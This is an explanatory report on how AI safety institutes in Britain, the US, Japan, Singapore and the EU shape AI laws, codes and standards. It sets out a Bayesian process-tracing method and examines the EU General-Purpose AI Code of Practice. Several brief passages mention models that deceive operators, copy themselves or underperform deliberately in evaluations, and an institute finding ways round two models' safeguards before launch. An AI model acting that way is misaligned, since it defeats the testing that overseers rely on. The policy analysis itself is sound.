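# How AI safety institutes have influenced laws, standards and codes of practice: the evidence

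## The institutes and the documents they might influence

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan, Singapore and others followed in 2024. The institutes publish their methods and some of their results, and they brief ministers and officials. Over the same period, governments have written many rules for AI, including an EU law and a code of practice under it, national bills, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), technical standards, and conditions for government purchasing. People disagree about how much the institutes' work has shaped these texts. Judging their influence requires knowing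 what the institutes can do and who writes each kind of document.

### What an institute does

The British institute (UK AISI) is the oldest. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between developers, governments, researchers and the public. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The department expected early evaluations to cover misuse (such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon), harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control (for instance, if a model can deceive its operators or copy itself).

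The results can be specific. The AI Security Institute, as UK AISI has called itself since 2025, found that two recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. An official could use that figure to estimate how soon open-weight models would match the capabilities of a restricted closed model. If the figure appeared in the notes to a bill, a reader could recognise its source.

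The department said from the start, in 2023, that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by October 2026 the government had introduced no legislation to do so, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

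UK AISI therefore relies on companies' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that consent does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A peer had raised a case of such disagreement with a minister in June 2026, during the House of Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that the company launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before release.

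The American centre also depends on developers' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists voluntary agreements with developers and help with voluntary standards among the centre's tasks, but it lists no power to compel anyone. According to NIST, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 that let it evaluate their models before deployment. The Japanese and Singaporean institutes have no power over developers either. To change a rule, any of these four bodies has to convince the people who write it.

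### The EU AI Office is a regulator

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024. People often count it among the institutes because it also evaluates models and employs technical staff, but its legal position is quite different. The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks, and extra duties on providers of the most capable ones, which carry "systemic risk". The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began to apply in August 2026.

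This matters for any claim of influence, because shaping EU documents is part of the AI Office's job as a regulator. The more interesting possibility is that the office, or the experts it convened, took methods from the British or American institute, neither of which has any standing in EU law.

| Body and its names | Founded | Host | Legal power over developers | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
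| UK AISI: AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute since February 2025 | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (move announced July 2026); before that the science department | None | Tests models by agreement; advises the Prime Minister |
| US AISI: AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI by October 2026 | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | Acting director only; staff report informally to the White House |
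| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Advisory; known for its guides to evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | None | Advisory; works beside the media and technology regulator IMDA, which launched the AI Verify testing framework |
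| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules for GPAI models | Enforcement powers in application since August 2026 |

### New names and new hosts

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the British institute's change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 (Kyle, 2025, letter to a committee chair). Ten days later, he said in a statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. That account fits poorly with the institute's founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among its first evaluation priorities. Any institute findings on bias that appear in a policy text therefore most likely date from its first fifteen months, before the name change.

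On 22 July 2026 the British government broke up the science department and divided its functions among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute goes to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The institute's home page still placed it in the old department on 12 October. The move put the institute closer to the centre of government, though it already had good access. Until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. In November the AI Security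 Institute (2026) wrote directly to the Prime Minister, whose office published the four-page letter the next day.

The Commerce Department renamed the American centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy, reported that the department also changed the centre's priorities to make it industry's main contact in government for testing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Within two weeks of the order, the centre was using its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

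ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier account from the news site The Information of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a bill in the summer to write the centre into law.

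CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Outsiders can't cite unpublished work, so whatever effect it has now will come through conversations that leave few traces. CAISI is also tasked with representing American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It may sometimes do this by keeping a passage out of a foreign text, which a search for borrowed wording would not detect.

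### Six kinds of document, and who writes them

A statute binds everyone it covers, and courts enforce it. In Britain, specialist government lawyers draft most bills that become law, on instructions from a department. In the United States, members of Congress introduce bills that their staff and Congress's own lawyers have drafted, often with help from outside groups. In the EU, the Commission writes the first text, and the Parliament and the member states amend it. An institute inside government can reach the officials who instruct the drafters, but its advice is mostly internal, and laws rarely cite their sources. Any evidence of its influence tends to be in explanatory notes, impact assessments and records of hearings.

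Statutes also leave much out. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found that ministers had not yet used the power. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, recommends that a law on the most advanced models should mostly leave thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to competent authorities. An AI safety institute knows more about these matters than a legislator does. If legislators follow that advice, institutes' work is more likely to appear in the documents that fill in a statute's details than in the statute itself.

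A code of practice is one of those. The AI Act provides for a code that shows providers of GPAI models how to meet their duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't has to show the regulator some other adequate way of complying. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups, the AI Office organised the process, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. An outsider could influence the code by sending comments, advising a chair, or publishing something useful that a chair read.

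Agency guidance is not directly binding. The main example is NIST's documents on AI, which agency staff write, usually release in draft for public comment, and then revise. Companies follow them because customers, insurers or courts may treat them as good practice, and legislators sometimes refer to them. The American centre is part of NIST, so its staff can write the guidance themselves. Their authorship is easy to establish, but it is little evidence of influence until someone outside the agency adopts the guidance.

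Committees write technical standards, and the main international one for AI is run jointly by two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. National standards bodies send experts, a project editor maintains the draft, and the members settle the text by consensus and ballot. To influence the text, an institute needs a seat in a national delegation or an ally who has one. Drafts usually circulate only among members, so it is hard to show who contributed which clause. A standard is voluntary until a law or contract requires it. In the EU, a company that complies with a standard the Commission has formally recognised under the AI Act is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

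Purchasing rules bind government buyers and affect companies through the contracts those buyers sign. The Office of Management and Budget writes them for American federal agencies, and Japan's Digital Agency has written them for generative AI. The officials who write these rules need questions that a buyer without technical training can ask a supplier. A published evaluation guide is already close to a list of such questions, so institute work suits purchasing rules better than the little attention they get would suggest.

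Parliamentary committee reports, the last of the six documents, are the weakest in law because they have no legal force. A committee of members makes recommendations, and the government has to respond. Ministers have two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), for example. The members agree the text, working with their staff from written and oral evidence. Committee reports are also the easiest of the six to trace. *Guardrails for growth*, for example, has footnotes that point to numbered questions in the hearings, and it ends with lists of witnesses and written submissions.

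### Two views of the institutes

Ministers have presented the institutes as a source of evidence for policy from the beginning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the British institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks and so inform government decisions. The institute describes a broader aim of working with others "to shape global policymaking". Some who hold this view see the lack of legal power as an advantage. The Tony Blair Institute argues that turning UK AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body, and if it lost that trust, it could lose access to the unreleased models it needs to produce its evidence.

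The opposing view is that the institutes are advisory bodies whose findings rarely bind anyone. The peer who raised the Fable 5 and Mythos case called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" for models this capable and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work as invaluable, but its list of ten gaps in the British framework included the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to halt deployment. In Washington, critics of the centre's closer tie to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

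The critics and defenders are partly discussing different things. The critics' best examples concern companies' release decisions, but a finding that fails to stop a launch can still supply wording for a code or standard a year later. When defenders say that an institute exists to inform decisions, they are describing its purpose, which a minister can do even if the institute's work has not changed any rule.

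## How to test a claim that an institute influenced a text

Showing that an institute's work changed a rule requires tracing a specific finding to a specific clause and ruling out other explanations for the clause. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means examining the evidence within a single case to decide between rival explanations of it. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, compares it to diagnosing a patient or investigating a crime.

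A true claim has to pass a "hoop" test. Many false claims pass too, so passing adds little support, but failing almost rules the claim out. For example, an institute's work can't have shaped a clause that the drafters settled before the work was done. A true claim can fail a "smoking gun" test, but passing one is strong evidence. A drafter's note that reads "we took this figure from the institute's report" would come close to confirming a claim of influence, but drafters seldom write such notes, so a claim without one may still be true. Most evidence is weaker than either kind. Process tracers call it "straw in the wind" evidence, and a similar phrase in two documents usually falls into this category.

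A test only makes a claim more or less probable. How much depends on how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bennett used to say that a claim must pass a hoop test to remain viable and that passing a smoking gun test was sufficient to confirm it, but later withdrew this wording as misleading. Investigators misread documents, some evidence is always out of reach, and there may be a better explanation that nobody has considered. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) similarly argues that one can always imagine another cause that could have produced even the strongest smoking gun.

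### The steps, in order

This section uses one invented example to explain the whole procedure. In March, an institute publishes a report recommending that experts spend at least 150 hours trying to get a model to show a dangerous capability before its developer concludes that the model lacks it. In November, a government publishes a code of practice, and clause 12 sets the same 150-hour minimum. The institute claims that it influenced the code.

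That claim is too broad to test, because the code has many clauses and most of them may have nothing to do with the institute. A narrower claim would link a specific finding to a specific clause, for example that clause 12 requires 150 hours because of the March report. Narrow claims are also more plausible. Carol Weiss, who worked with the American government on the use of research, wrote in 1979 that most studies have no visible effect on policy. According to AcaWiki's summary of her paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the few that have a direct effect usually influence narrow, low-level decisions. Setting the number of hours in a testing clause is that kind of decision.

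Starting from a clause in the text is better than starting from an institute's report. Newson, King and colleagues (2018), in *Looking both ways*, reviewed 144 studies of how health research and health policy affect each other. Some of these started with a piece of research and looked for its effects, while others started with a policy and looked for its sources. Newson and colleagues concluded that starting from the research can overstate its influence, because the investigator may miss everything else that went into the decision. Starting from the policy is likely to give a more accurate picture, though a single document shows only the outcome of a long debate. An investigator with enough time can do both.

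The next step is to compare when the drafters could first have known of the finding with when the 150-hour minimum first entered a draft. The publication dates, March and November, are only a starting point, because an institute may show officials its results months before publishing them, and a drafting group may have agreed on a number long before the public saw it.

Comparing successive drafts narrows down when the wording changed. If clause 12 specified "adequate time" in the June draft and 150 hours in the September draft, the investigator can focus on what happened in those three months.

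The wording of a text can also be evidence of influence. Wang (2026) argues in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* that different causes may produce the same kind of outcome but tend to leave different details in it. For example, if a party drew electoral districts to favour itself, one would expect oddly shaped districts and a gap between its share of the votes and its share of the seats. In a policy text, useful details include an unusual number, an odd definition, a list in a peculiar order or a copied mistake. A general requirement that companies test their models is weak evidence because it could have come from many sources.

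Wang also draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event influences another if changing the details of the first would have changed the details of the second. Drafts sometimes show this. If the institute had corrected its figure to 120 hours in July, and the September draft had said 120, the case for influence would be much stronger than one based on a single match.

The investigator then looks for attribution in footnotes, explanatory notes, impact assessments, replies to consultations and the drafters' public statements. The attribution has to connect the institute's work to the clause, because a citation alone can mean very little. *Does citation matter?* (Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2018) examined 86 government documents on childhood obesity from New South Wales. The documents most often cited research to support a policy argument or a choice of solution, and the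 researchers could not always tell whether a cited study had affected anything. Officials had evidently also considered some research that they did not cite.

The next step after attribution is to identify the channel, the route by which the finding reached a drafter. It may be a citation, a witness at a hearing, a briefing, a seat on a committee or a member of staff who changed jobs. The usual records are minutes, witness lists and published diaries. A channel shows that influence was possible. Wang reports the philosopher Rosa Runhardt's objection that process tracing can find every step in a chain of events without showing that each step caused the next. The same objection applies here, because a drafter could attend an institute's briefing and later take the finding from someone else.

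The institute and the drafters may both have drawn on a common source, meaning an earlier document or practice. The quickest place to look for one is the footnotes of the institute's report. If the institute took a figure such as 150 hours from an older standard for testing computer security, the drafters could have done the same. In that case, the useful evidence is anything the institute added or changed that also appears in the drafters' text, since they could not have found it in the older standard.

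The last step is to ask what the drafters would have written without the institute. Runhardt suggests comparing similar cases in which the supposed cause was absent, such as a neighbouring country's code whose drafters had no contact with the institute. Wang replies that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find. Earlier drafts and rival proposals are often a better guide. If several companies had already suggested minimums of between 100 and 200 hours, the institute only settled which number in that range was used. Its influence was much greater if every other comment opposed any minimum.

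### Four grades of evidence, and a separate category

The results of these steps fall into four grades, here with examples from the invented code.

| Grade | Evidence | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed use | The policy text or its drafters name institute work as a basis for what the text says | A note to clause 12 gives the March report as the reason for the 150-hour minimum |
| Traceable match | Distinctive institute content appears later in the policy text, and documents show a route between them | There is no such note, but minutes show institute staff presenting the figure to the drafting group in July, and it first appears in the September draft |
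| Resemblance | The texts are similar and the dates fit, but no document shows a route | Clause 12 asks for "prolonged testing by experts", and no record connects the drafters with the institute |
| Claim only | Someone says that the institute had influence, and no document bears it out | The institute's annual report says that its research "shaped the code" and names no clause |

A statement that an institute's report was the basis for a clause is an attribution if it comes from a drafter, but only a claim if it comes from the institute. A citation in a list of further reading is not an attributed use, because it doesn't identify the institute's work as the basis for any part of the text. Even with a documented meeting, a resemblance is not a traceable match if the shared content is so general that the drafters could have thought of it on their own.

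The grades rank the strength of the evidence, not how much the institute changed. An attributed use may concern one number in one clause, while an institute may have reversed a whole policy in a private conversation that nobody can document.

An investigator should record assigned roles separately from attributed uses, because a text can contain both and people often cite assigned roles as proof of influence. Suppose a new law requires developers to give the institute access to their models and pays it £20 million a year to test them. The law is good evidence that legislators value the institute or need somebody to do the work, but it is no evidence that any of the institute's findings shaped the law.

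### Use that changes a decision and use that decorates one

An attribution can correctly identify where a sentence came from and still mislead about why the government acted. Policy researchers have worked on this problem for decades. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes Weiss's typology of how officials use research. In instrumental use, they apply it directly to a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how they think about a problem. In tactical use, they cite it to support or attack a position. In imposed use, a rule requires them to apply evidence. Other scholars add symbolic use, in which an organisation collects research without really intending to act on it.

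The most important distinction in testing a claim of influence is between evidence that changed a decision and evidence used to justify one already made. The second seems to be more common. The National Research Council quotes with approval the view that officials who use science are more likely to be justifying an opinion they hold than forming a new one. Both uses occur in the same offices. In *Reframing knowledge translation for health policy in Kenya*, researchers who observed Kenyan officials saw them use an analysis of the health workforce to decide where to put resources, and also saw research used to defend decisions already taken.

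Officials' own accounts don't settle whether the evidence persuaded them or they acted for other reasons. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, explains that politicians have a strong incentive to present a choice as good policy when they made it for electoral or personal reasons, and that memoirs and interviews suffer from the same bias. Even sincere accounts can be wrong, because people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. A minister who backed a rule under pressure may come to believe the evidence for it and later recall having been persuaded by it.

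Private records are usually better evidence than public ones, and what they leave out can be as useful as what they contain. Jacobs studied how the German government designed the first public pension scheme, enacted in 1889. The archives show that officials privately reasoned about pensions as a form of insurance. They contain no sign that anyone considered whether a later government might raid the accumulated fund, although anyone thinking politically would have seen the danger. The fund was gone within thirty years. This omission is evidence that the officials really did think of pensions as insurance. Similarly, if an institute's testing method omits an important kind of misuse and a code omits it too, the shared omission may be better evidence of influence than shared wording.

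When private records are missing, comparing drafts can still help. If the 150-hour minimum was already in the June draft and the footnote citing the institute was added in September, the footnote was probably added to support a decision already made. It may still be useful to the institute because, as the National Research Council points out, opponents find evidence harder to ignore once officials argue from it.

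Conceptual use is the hardest to detect. Weiss thought that most social research reaches policy this way, through ideas that spread slowly among officials and the informed public. An institute could convince a generation of civil servants that models may deceive their testers, yet no clause in any document could be traced to the institute. The four grades will therefore undercount this kind of influence.

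### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far each kind of evidence should move a reader. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

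The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers that follow are made up.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the March report influenced clause 12. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The reader then finds a wording match and judges it twice as likely if the report influenced the clause as if it didn't. The odds double to 0.86, a probability of about 46%, so the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

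Next the reader looks for an explicit attribution. Suppose drafters credit a report 20% of the time when it influenced them and 1% of the time when it didn't, perhaps out of courtesy. An attribution is then 20 times as likely if the report influenced the drafters. Finding one therefore raises the odds of influence from 0.86 to about 17, which is a probability of about 94%.

If the reader finds no attribution, the calculation uses the chance that drafters leave the report out, which is 80% if it influenced them and 99% if it didn't. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81, which lowers the odds from 0.86 to 0.69 and the probability from 46% to about 41%. Looking for an attribution is therefore a smoking gun test, meaning that finding one nearly settles the question but finding none changes the probability only slightly.

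A hoop test can weaken a claim much more than it can strengthen it. Suppose the starting probability is again 30%, and the dates are in the right order 99% of the time if there was influence and 80% of the time if there wasn't. Finding them in the right order raises the probability only to about 35%, while finding them in the wrong order cuts it to about 2%.

The starting figure matters less when the evidence is strong. A sceptic who began at 10% and an enthusiast who began at 60% would reach 82% and 98% after finding both the match and the attribution. With the match alone, they would reach only 15% and 71%. The formula can also be used backwards to check whether someone's confidence is justified. Bennett calculates that someone who moves from 40% to 95% must have seen evidence about 28 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From 30%, the ratio would have to be about 44,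 and a few similar phrases are much weaker evidence than that.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. If clause 12 quotes the March report and a footnote cites the report as the source, the footnote already explains the matching wording, so counting both would count the same evidence twice. Several weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent.

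Political scientists disagree about whether to write such numbers down, and some think they give a false impression of precision. Bennett sets out the argument that anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence has already made these assumptions, and that numbers let other people see them. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, show how much the result can depend on the assumptions. In their example, a researcher has twelve pieces of evidence about why a democracy broke down, and nine of them, including a revealing secret memo, favour one explanation. The researcher rates the memo at 50 to 1 and each ordinary item at 5 to 1, and gets combined odds of 156,250 to 1. A more cautious colleague rates them at 2 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and gets about 15 to 1 from the same evidence.

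López and colleagues propose counting the items for each side instead of rating them. Their main calculation gives a ratio of about 20.7, just above their threshold of 20. But if the researcher's search was even 1 per cent more likely to turn up favourable items than unfavourable ones, the result drops below the threshold. This warning applies to studies of institutes, because someone who searches policy texts for an institute's phrases will find the matches and miss the clauses that came from elsewhere.

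### Common errors

Even a traceable match may not be evidence of influence if both texts drew on a common source. If an older security standard contains the 150-hour figure, the match with clause 12 may be just as likely without the institute's influence as with it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the reader's estimate stays at 30%. A common source can also produce several matches that look like separate evidence of influence. If a code, a bill and a technical standard all took a definition from the same older document, an institute whose glossary uses that definition will match all three without having influenced any of them.

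Sometimes the policy shaped the institute's work. For example, a ministry might decide in January to make companies report incidents, then ask its institute for a study. The study comes out in April and the bill in June. The study precedes the bill, which may even cite it, but the study exists because of the ministry's decision. Commissioning letters, work plans and ministers' earlier speeches can reveal this.

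Several documents that credit an institute may all repeat the institute's own claim. Suppose an institute claims in its annual report that it influenced a clause, a minister repeats the claim in Parliament, a newspaper quotes the minister, and the institute's next report cites the newspaper. All four documents then rest on the institute's word. Outside assessments can also rely on self-assessment. *Looking both ways* found that studies that begin from research tend to ask researchers about the impact of their own work. A similar problem arises when an institute and the drafters share an employer. The American centre is part of NIST, so when a NIST document cites the centre, the agency is citing itself.

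Staff moves are a good way for an institute's ideas to reach the people writing a text, but they are weak evidence that the institute influenced it. Specialists move between institutes, companies and ministries, and some, like Jade Leung, hold two posts at once. They bring what they learned in every earlier job, and might have given the same advice if they had never worked at an institute. Jacobs adds that people in power tend to choose agents who share their goals. A minister who already wants compulsory testing will probably hire an adviser who wants it too, so the resulting rule might have come from either of them.

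Confidential advice causes the opposite error, because it can change a text without leaving evidence that an investigator can find. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021) recommend asking whether the people involved had any reason to leave traces before counting missing evidence against a claim. Officials who brief ministers in private often have reasons to avoid leaving any. Even in a field as open as public health, researchers had to request 28% of the New South Wales obesity documents from the health ministry because they were not public. The researchers did not look for cabinet briefing notes, since the law probably kept those secret.

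Failing to find evidence of influence is therefore usually weak evidence that there was none, but how weak depends on the kind of document. After the wording match, the reader put the probability of influence at 46%. If clause 12 were in a statute, where influence might produce a public attribution only 2% of the time, finding no attribution would leave that figure at 46%. If it were a recommendation in a parliamentary committee report with a footnote for nearly every claim, influence might produce an attribution 90% of the time, and finding none would cut the figure to about 8%.

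## Did institute evaluation methods shape the EU code of practice?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one of the policy texts most likely to contain the institutes' methods. It sets out how companies should test their most capable models, which is work the institutes do themselves, and someone who had helped build UK AISI's evaluation teams co-led the group that drafted the testing provisions. But the final text does not attribute any evaluation method to an institute, although the drafters named some of their other sources. Most of what they asked for could have come from the AI Act, companies' safety policies or ordinary scientific practice.

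### From Article 55 to the final text

The AI Act gives little detail on how to test a model. Article 55 obliges providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing such as red teaming. It also covers reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify who should do the testing or how long it should take. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the code as the rules that put Articles 53 and 55 into operation. Article 56 provides for the code and requires its makers to take international approaches into account.

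Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, about a month after Britain and the United States announced their institutes. The institutes were therefore too new to have had much influence on the Act's duty to do adversarial testing.

The AI Office opened the drafting process with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended, according to a Commission announcement reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), an EU policy news site. The office had appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to turn participants' comments into a text. Nine of them led the groups on risk assessment, technical mitigation and company governance.

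The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening meeting. By the time of Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they had received 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to the first draft. Comments on the second draft were due by 15 January 2025, and the third came out on 11 March. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May and finished on 10 July. The evaluation rules are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), written by the nine experts who led the three groups on systemic risk.

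The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not listed. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently.

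### What the drafters changed

The table compares the first, second and final versions.

| Subject | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (comments due January 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes by name | Drafters promise to take account of institutes' "standards or metrics" and invite institutes' input | Same promise about standards or metrics | No such promise; companies must consider risk information from the institutes' international network if the AI Office endorses it for this purpose |
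| Elicitation (bringing out what a model can really do) | "Best-in-class", using methods such as fine-tuning and scaffolding | Match what misusers could realistically do; guard against deliberate underperformance | Match misusers' abilities and the expected use of the model; guard against deception |
| Rigour | "High scientific rigour", with no definition | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability, with percentage targets | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, with no targets |
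| Evaluators' resources | Enough time, model access and computing power | Adds staff and engineering budgets | Adds access to model internals where appropriate, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| External evaluators | "Sufficient" independent testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office | Only if the model may pose new risks or the company lacks expertise; government bodies may do it | Required unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find a qualified evaluator; no mention of government bodies as evaluators |
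| Safeguard testing | Report how well mitigations work | Compare the risk with and without mitigations | Test mitigations under attack, in proportion to how much the company relies on them |

The chairs also cut the commitments on systemic risk from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and 10 in the final chapter. In the third draft they dropped the numerical performance indicators, which were some of the best potential evidence of where the text came from. For example, one indicator in the second draft set the engineering time spent on elicitation for the highest risks at 75% of the time spent on the company's largest non-safety project. An investigator could search institute publications for a figure like that, but the final wording, "at least state-of-the-art", could have come from almost any source.

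Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes the promise about institutes' standards or metrics in its drafting principles, as an example of the international approaches that Article 56 mentions. The draft identifies no particular standard or metric and no clause based on one. The promise is evidence that the drafters meant to consult institute work, but it doesn't attribute any part of the draft to that work.

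The only mention of institutes in the final chapter is in Measure 2.1, on identifying risks. Companies have to consider relevant information from the AI Office, from the Act's scientific panel, and from other initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes" that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. This gives institutes a role through which their findings could affect companies' risk assessments in future, if the AI Office agrees.

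The second draft would have given the institutes a larger role. It allowed government bodies to act as external assessors. The chairs said this opened the way to "mutual recognition" of test results between countries, and that an assessor wouldn't have to be resident in the EU. Under that wording, a company could have counted a UK AISI test towards its EU duties. An institute may still qualify under the final chapter's general criteria, but the drafters no longer mention the possibility.

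The code's drafters named outside sources on other subjects. The final chapter gives a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, as an example of relevant security guidance, and the governance provisions in the second draft cite the Institute of Internal Auditors. The drafters might therefore be expected to credit sources for evaluation too. The lack of any credit to an institute is some evidence against influence, but it is weak because they may have had diplomatic reasons not to name one foreign government's institute in an EU compliance document. The American institute had also just changed its name and priorities when the final text came out.

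### The people and the contacts

The best-documented channel is the people who drafted the code. Alexander Zacherl was a vice-chair of Working Group 2, which covered risk assessment and evaluations. According to the Commission's biographies, which IEU Monitoring reproduced, Zacherl helped build UK AISI's technical research team and its autonomous systems evaluations team when the institute began. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of the group on technical mitigation, co-founded the institute while advising the British science secretary. Two of the chapter's nine authors therefore already had direct experience of UK AISI. A third, Markus Anderljung, had been seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, but the biography mentions no work at the institute.

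Zacherl's position makes it quite likely that experience gained at UK AISI affected the evaluation provisions in some way. It is much harder to credit the institute itself, because both vice-chairs had also worked in AI research elsewhere. Zacherl had earlier worked on simulations for AI research at DeepMind, and Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the Montréal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who chaired Rajkumar's group.

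There is less evidence that the institutes formally participated. The Commission invited companies, industry bodies, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to join the process, but did not list foreign governments' institutes as a category. The chairs wrote in the first draft that they needed input from "the AI Safety institutes", but this doesn't show that any institute replied.

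The AI Office and UK AISI seem to have had fairly loose contact during the drafting. In a March 2025 policy brief, *Looking Ahead*, published in the month of the third draft, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out ways for the two bodies to cooperate. They suggested a memorandum of understanding as "a starting point" for coordinating on evaluations. Both bodies belonged to the international network of institutes, had attended its first meeting in San Francisco and had contributed to the International AI Safety Report. The AI Office had also held what it called technical dialogues with the American institute. But most of the brief is about what the AI Office and UK AISI could do together, such as sharing evaluation tools, dividing up research and recognising each other's results.

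The same brief shows that UK AISI had much more technical experience than the AI Office. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, published a collection of benchmark tests and run joint pre-deployment tests with its American counterpart. The AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser, so it had good reason to borrow methods. Thurnherr and colleagues thought that UK AISI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "could play an important role" for the office and for companies showing compliance, but they did not report that it already had.

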